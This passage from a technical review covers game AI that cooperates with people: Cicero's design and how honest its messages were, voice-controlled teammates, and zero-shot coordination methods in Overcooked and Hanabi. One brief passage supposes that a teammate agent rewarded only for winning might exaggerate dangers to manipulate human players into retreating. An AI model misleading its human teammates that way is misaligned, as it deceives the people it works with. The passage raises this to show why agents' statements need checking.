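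Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why they did not rely on self-play alone. Self-play's guarantees in two-player zero-sum games do not extend to games with cooperation, where it may settle on habits that people do not share. They had seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play agent was superhuman in the two-player version but did poorly in games with several people.

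Cicero therefore has two main parts. The first is a planner, which predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's move. Its networks learned by self-play with a penalty for deviating too far from human play, much as magnetic mirror descent penalizes deviation from a reference policy. The second is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which learned to write messages from 40,408 human games containing 12.9 million messages.

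The planner guides the language model through an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label each message in the human games with an intent. Players lie and change their minds, so the moves that followed a message were not a reliable label. The researchers therefore trained another model on games where the players seemed truthful, and used it to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended with that message. During a game, the planner supplies the intent, the language model writes a message to match, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical or unwise.

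Experts rated messages written for 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

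That result does not show how much the conversation helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 further games between Cicero and people. Copies of Cicero won 20, but they filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all players were equally strong.

Cicero's messages seem to have mattered little. When it played only against copies of itself, sending meaningful messages instead of random ones gained it at most 0.2 territories on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Starting as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 territories. In games with people, Cicero's suggestions changed the other player's plan 11% of the time, while people's suggestions to each other did so 21% of the time.

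Cicero was more reliable than people believed. It wrote about the move it planned to make that turn, so its messages were normally true when sent, though the plan could change later. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero generally did not lie, for good strategic reasons. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken promises in 0.8% of its messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Their detector was right only about half the time, so these rates are rough. But the human players suspected a lie in 14% of Cicero's messages and 7% of each other's.

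Later work has moved away from Cicero's specialized design. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software for testing any large language model on the full game. It also cites Richelieu, which improves a language model through self-play, and DipLLM, which needs only a little extra training.

### Voice-driven teammates in 2025 and 2026

Game companies have begun to build AI teammates that respond to speech. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Tencent's shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. Software converts the player's speech to text, and a small, fast model extracts the action and its target. Commands it interprets with low confidence go to a larger language model. Another component finds the object the player means, such as "the red door", and a behavior tree, a hand-written set of rules for acting, carries out the command.

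The system chose the right action for 87.2% of 2,550 commands from live play and took about 0.6 seconds to interpret a command and find its target. In a survey of 24 regular players, all of whom had used the system before, most preferred it to a menu of fixed commands. The survey collected opinions about which mode helped them win and did not measure win rates.

PUBG Ally, a voice-enabled teammate that Krafton built for PUBG: Battlegrounds, was available in a public test from June 17 to 30, 2026. NVIDIA supplied the speech recognition and the language model, and published an interview with Ally's developers. The language model has 2 billion parameters and runs on the player's own computer because cloud models responded too slowly. It looks up facts about the match through software tools, while a behavior tree handles movement and aiming. Krafton limited Ally to one map and one mode and refined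 it with feedback from over a thousand players. The interview includes no figures for response delay or win rate, so the claim that Ally feels like "a real squadmate" is based on players' comments.

Ubisoft has published still less evidence. Players can talk to the squadmates in its Teammates prototype, according to GameVibe's *Ubisoft Built AI Squadmates That Listen*. In November 2026 the company turned the prototype's team into a subsidiary, Motherbrain, to develop characters with memory and other tools, as Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026) reports.

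The most carefully tested system gives advice but does not play. In *LeagueBot* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2026), 33 novices played League of Legends once with a voice assistant and once without. With it, they found the game less demanding and felt less tense, rating their tension 3.6 instead of 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Their win rate did not change significantly, but with 33 games per condition, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points.

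In the pilot test, the assistant sometimes startled players during fights by speaking unprompted, so Lee and colleagues turned that feature off. That made it less annoying, but an assistant that only answers questions can't warn players of an ambush they haven't noticed.

F.A.C.U.L., PUBG Ally and *Adaptive Command* (2025) do not act through policies learned by self-play. In *Adaptive Command*, a player discusses StarCraft II strategy aloud with a language model, which recommends one of several rule-based policies. Hand-written rules make commands easy to connect to actions because a programmer has already defined actions such as "take cover", but a self-play network has no such labeled parts.

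### What a talking teammate still needs

An agent's language has to be grounded, meaning that what it says reflects what its policy will do and what it hears changes the policy. Decoders could predict from OpenAI Five's memory which buildings its heroes would attack, and a language model could start from these predictions and turn them into sentences. Tencent's meta-commands let an agent act on messages about places on a map. Cicero's intents link both speaking and listening to the policy, but in a turn-based game. Nobody appears to have combined these methods in a fast-paced game.

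At 150 words a minute, a four-word voice command takes 1.6 seconds to say, and F.A.C.U.L. needs another 0.6 seconds to interpret it. In those 2.2 seconds, OpenAI Five would make about 17 decisions. An enemy's stun can land in 0.3 seconds. Voice therefore suits plans that last many seconds, like Tencent's 20-second commands, and the policy has to handle anything faster by itself.

Teammates share a payoff, so they have less reason to lie about their intentions than Diplomacy players do. An agent is more likely to say something fluent that has no connection to its policy, or something true that goes out of date. If it says "I'm coming" and turns back two seconds later, it should tell its teammates that it has turned back. An agent that learned to speak only by being rewarded for wins might also exaggerate a danger, because frightened teammates retreat sooner. A developer would therefore have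 to check its statements against its later actions, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did with Cicero.

A good test would follow Gao and colleagues' design, in which the same people play with a teammate whose channel works, one that ignores messages and one that responds at random, without knowing which is which. For voice, researchers would add a fourth condition with only map signals, to find out whether speech is worth its delay. Reliably detecting a gain of 12 points, like the one top players got from meta-commands, takes about 280 games per condition, and a gain of 5 points takes about 1,600. Luo and colleagues note that evaluation is much better established for game-playing than for systems that adapt to people during play.

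## Can agents trained by self-play cooperate with partners they have never met?

An agent that can communicate must still choose actions that fit its partner's, and self-play trains it only with copies of itself. Any convention that works between two copies earns full reward, however arbitrary it is, so an agent can play well with its own copy and badly with everyone else. Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. Researchers usually test it through cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play as teammates.

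### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a two-player game. Each player pulls one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

Consider a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they receive nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine, depending on the random start of training, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average. Agents that have never met do better if both choose the tenth lever, the only one that differs from the rest, and receive 0.9. Self-play never finds this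 strategy because two copies of the same agent receive more by agreeing on any of the other nine.

Competitive games hide the weakness of planning for perfect play from others. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small examples. In the competitive one, a player who plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs, while in the cooperative one, a player who plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner errs.

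### People on OpenAI Five's team

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI staged a game between mixed teams. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played on one side and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other, each pair with three copies of the network. Sheever said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". OpenAI reported that its testers enjoyed playing alongside the bots and learned from them. The company had considered such a match for August 2018 but assumed the bots would need special training, so the result surprised its researchers. According to WIN.gg, 18,689 players later tried the cooperative mode of the public Arena, while 15,019 played against the system.

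OpenAI published these impressions but no win rates for mixed teams. The show match could not provide such evidence because both sides had three copies of the agent, so a mixed team was certain to win. Carroll and colleagues add that strong results for mixed teams in Dota 2 may come from the agents' individual skill. Three excellent players can make up for two weaker teammates without coordinating with them.

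In training, OpenAI Five met older versions of itself only as opponents, so it never had to work with a much weaker teammate. The random heroes, items and lane assignments in its training games may have helped it cope with teammates who behaved oddly, but nobody tested this. OpenAI could easily have run a cross-play test by putting OpenAI Five and Rerun on one team, but Berner and colleagues report only how the two did against each other.

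### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a test in which individual skill counts for less, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. The test has five kitchens that create different difficulties, such as a narrow space where the cooks collide or a counter that separates the onions from the pots.

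The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen to give agents a more human partner in training. They used behavior cloning to train a network to copy the recorded choices, then trained an agent with PPO to play alongside that network. A second network, trained to copy different recordings, served as the test partner.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. Agents trained with a model that imitates humans did much better with that partner. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, when 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

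In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they always went around in one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

Training agents with a model that imitates people depends on the model being good, and the models were poor in the two kitchens where the agents gained no clear advantage. The models also could not adapt to their partners. Real people learned to work around an inflexible agent, which may be why the self-play agents did less badly with them than in simulation.

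The gains may have come from variety rather than from anything human about the partner, because the imitation behaved more erratically than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but a later method did better with variety alone.

### A varied set of partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. Agents from different runs learned different conventions, and the three versions of each agent differed in skill. They then trained a new agent to play with all 96 partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

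OpenAI Five's past opponents protected it against forgetting how to beat old strategies. Here, the past versions are teammates, and they matter even more:

| Partner in testing | Deliveries with all 96 partners in training | Deliveries with only the 32 finished partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

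Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a series of different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average across the five kitchens, more than teams whose agent had trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred this agent as a partner. People stood still for much of their games, which an agent trained only with an expert copy of itself has rarely seen.

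The method relies on its set of partners covering what people do. That is plausible in a small kitchen, but Strouse and colleagues warn that a complex game might need an unrealistic number of partners. For Dota 2, 32 runs the size of Rerun would take 4,800 petaflop/s-days, six times what OpenAI Five used, before training of the final agent began. Shorter runs might suffice, since weak partners are useful too.

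People do not fit neatly into separate conventions either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that none of the 25 people who played in the ring-shaped kitchen followed any single convention perfectly, and that of the four agents tested, only the one trained to find several different conventions scored above the average for an expert human partner.

### Hanabi

In Overcooked, the cooks can see everything. Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, adds hidden information because each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The 50-card deck has five colors, and the team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each color, for a maximum of 25 points.

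On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If it does not fit a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which regains a hint token.
- Spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one color or one number.

The team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore infer their teammates' intentions from hints. If a teammate points out a single red card for no obvious reason, that card is probably playable now.

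Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, compared learning programs with hand-written ones in self-play. In their scoring, as in the published rules, a team that loses all three lives gets zero. These are some of the average scores:

| Program | Type | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written code for packing information into hints | 19.45 | 24.89 |
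| Rainbow | Learned from 100 million steps | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | Learned from 20 billion steps | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| BAD | Learned, and tracks what all players can infer | 23.92 | not tested |

Bard and colleagues then paired ten of the best ACHA agents from separate runs. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply with the others, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves. Scores fell because the agents had learned different conventions. One agent used color hints to mean that the partner could discard their fourth card, while another used the color to show which card to play.

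### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to prevent such agreements. Self-play maximizes the team's expected score $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for two partners' policies. Other-Play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabelings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn at random. In the lever game, relabeling moves the partner's choice to a random one of the nine equal levers, so any of them earns 0.11. The odd lever always stays put and earns 0.9.

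In Hanabi, the relabelings are the 120 permutations of the five colors. During training, each player sees the colors permuted at random, so a convention such as "red means play your newest card" fails because the partner may see the hint as blue.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network's design and the random seed. One variant added the task of predicting whether the agent's own cards were playable, which encourages the agent to rely on facts.

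| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, Other-Play and the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 board game club members who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. On the same deck, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. The averages include points earned by teams that ran out of lives, which happened in 45% of the Other-Play agent's games and 85% of the self-play agent's, so both would be much lower under the official rules.

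Other-Play needs to know the game's symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues point out that finding them is computationally hard, and their *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports competitive results without them. Agents trained with Other-Play can still develop conventions that do not depend on symmetry. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are swapped but would confuse a human partner.

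### Starting from facts

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further and removed conventions altogether, then added them back in a controlled way. An ordinary agent interprets a partner's past actions by assuming that the partner follows the same policy as itself. Off-belief learning separates the past from the future. It starts with a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and learns a new policy $\pi_1$ by valuing each situation as

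$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $h$ is what the player has observed, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each possible true history $\tau$, assuming everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. From then on, everyone follows $\pi_1$.

Suppose $\pi_0$ acts at random. The agent then takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green, because a random player has no reason for giving it. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it can count on its partner to use the facts sensibly afterwards. An agent trained with a random partner would not learn this, since that partner would waste the hints.

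Hu and colleagues proved that a given $\pi_0$ always leads to the same $\pi_1$, regardless of the random initialization. In practice, learned networks match only approximately. The convention-free policy scored 20.92 in self-play, about three points below the best agents with conventions. Repeating the process with $\pi_1$ as the new starting policy adds simple inferences, such as that a partner who passes up a move that looks good has probably seen a reason not to make it.

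The theory covers turn-based games, and the learning method has to simulate situations that never happened, which would take a lot of computation in Dota 2. Another weakness is that human partners often do rely on conventions, as the 2026 results below show.

### Helping the human teammate

These methods all maximize the team's score, but a team can win without its human member enjoying the game. In experiments by Strouse and colleagues, human players delivered about as much soup with an agent trained alongside partners that imitated humans as with one trained in a population of agents that learned together, but they clearly preferred the first.

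In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Tencent researchers trained agents for Honor of Kings to help human teammates while keeping their ability to win. They described a player's experience by the goals the player hopes to reach during a match. The training estimates how far a person would get with ordinary agents as teammates, and credits an agent only for what the person achieves beyond that baseline. Without the baseline, an agent paired with a strong player would earn credit for what the player could have done without its help. In tests with people, players got closer to their goals and preferred these agents. The approach depends on choosing goals that capture what people enjoy, which may differ between players.

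### New kitchens and programs written by language models

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many kitchens, so that it would have to learn general ways of cooperating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with fictitious co-play in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of self-play partners across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners, also in randomly generated kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires predicting the partner's actions to some extent.

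The agent never trained in the five standard kitchens but outscored agents that had trained in each of them separately. In a study with 73 people and two of these kitchens, it earned the highest average score of six agents. Players also rated it the most adaptable. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores fell.

The newer *OvercookedV2* is harder because cooks may have to signal to each other which recipe to make. Self-play agents learn signals such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with an agent from another training run, they stall or keep delivering the wrong dish. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that neither Other-Play nor fictitious co-play solved the problem, although its tests of fictitious co-play used few partners.

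Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, did far better by having language models write the players as computer programs. Each model received a description of the game and had up to two hours to write a program, test it in games with a copy of itself and revise it. The instructions asked for a program that would work with partners written independently. The finished program played without the language model. This table shows average scores over six *OvercookedV2* kitchens. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

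| Method | Score with its own copy | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. This may be because all the models learned from similar human writing, which gives them a shared sense of what an action means, much like the one people rely on with strangers. The models may also have recognized the kitchens from their training data, but this is less likely because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens.

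The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would each score as high as possible with a copy of itself, the strongest models wrote the most specialized programs, whose scores dropped the most in cross-play. Self-play training has the same goal, so its narrow conventions come from that goal as well as from the way it learns.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also tested partners modeled on people. One set of bots was trained on more than 147,000 human games. The other partner, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows written conventions that an online group of players agreed on. Some programs received those conventions in plain English. The hybrid method trains a neural network by self-play and adds a reward for choosing the same actions as such a program.

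| Method | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same with a strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
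| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The programs played worse with copies of themselves than the neural networks did with theirs, probably because it is hard to write rules for everything that a long history of play implies. The hybrid closed most of that gap and kept the conventions. It resembles Cicero, the Diplomacy program, whose planner also learned by self-play while staying close to human habits. Hanabi is far smaller than Dota 2, though, and a written program for a Dota hero would have to handle thousands of options several times a second.

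### Do simulated partners predict results with people?

Cross-play is easy to run, and a method whose agents cannot cooperate across training runs is a poor candidate for working with people. But a high cross-play score does not show that an agent will work with people. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues gave to the board game club scored 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people.

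In the 2026 Hanabi results, a strong entropy bonus raised PPO's score with other runs of the same method from 15.63 to 24.43 but did not improve its score with bots trained on human games. Runs of one method can share habits that people don't have, so cross-play tests only whether a method's habits are consistent across runs.

Partners that imitate people are a better guide to how well an agent will cooperate with people, but the choice of imitation can change the result. Agents trained with off-belief learning did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1's programs when paired with bots trained on human games, but far worse than those programs when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) notes that earlier Hanabi studies each built their own imitations of human players, which makes their results hard to compare. Unlike people, these imitations also don't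 learn during a game.

In Overcooked, tests with simulated partners have predicted fairly well how methods rank with real people. In the studies by Carroll, Strouse, Zhang and their colleagues, the agents that did best with imitations of people also did best with real people. The tests predicted the size of the advantage less reliably, and in Carroll and colleagues' study it was smaller with real people. Overcooked is also an easy case, because it has few ways to cooperate and, in its original form, no hidden information.

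Most of these studies pair one person with one agent, but a Dota 2 team could include several of each. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran what they believe is the first Overcooked study with teams of two people and one agent. Their method, which rewards agents for steering teammates toward good ways of cooperating, outscored the alternatives across tests that included 30 human participants.

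Chirra and colleagues have not yet tested their programs with people, and they warn against treating the simulated results as evidence that the programs cooperate well with humans. The studies with human players are short. Strouse and colleagues' volunteers played for about 20 minutes, divided among several agents, while professional Dota 2 players practice together for months. Nobody in these studies measured whether a person and an agent get better together over months of play.
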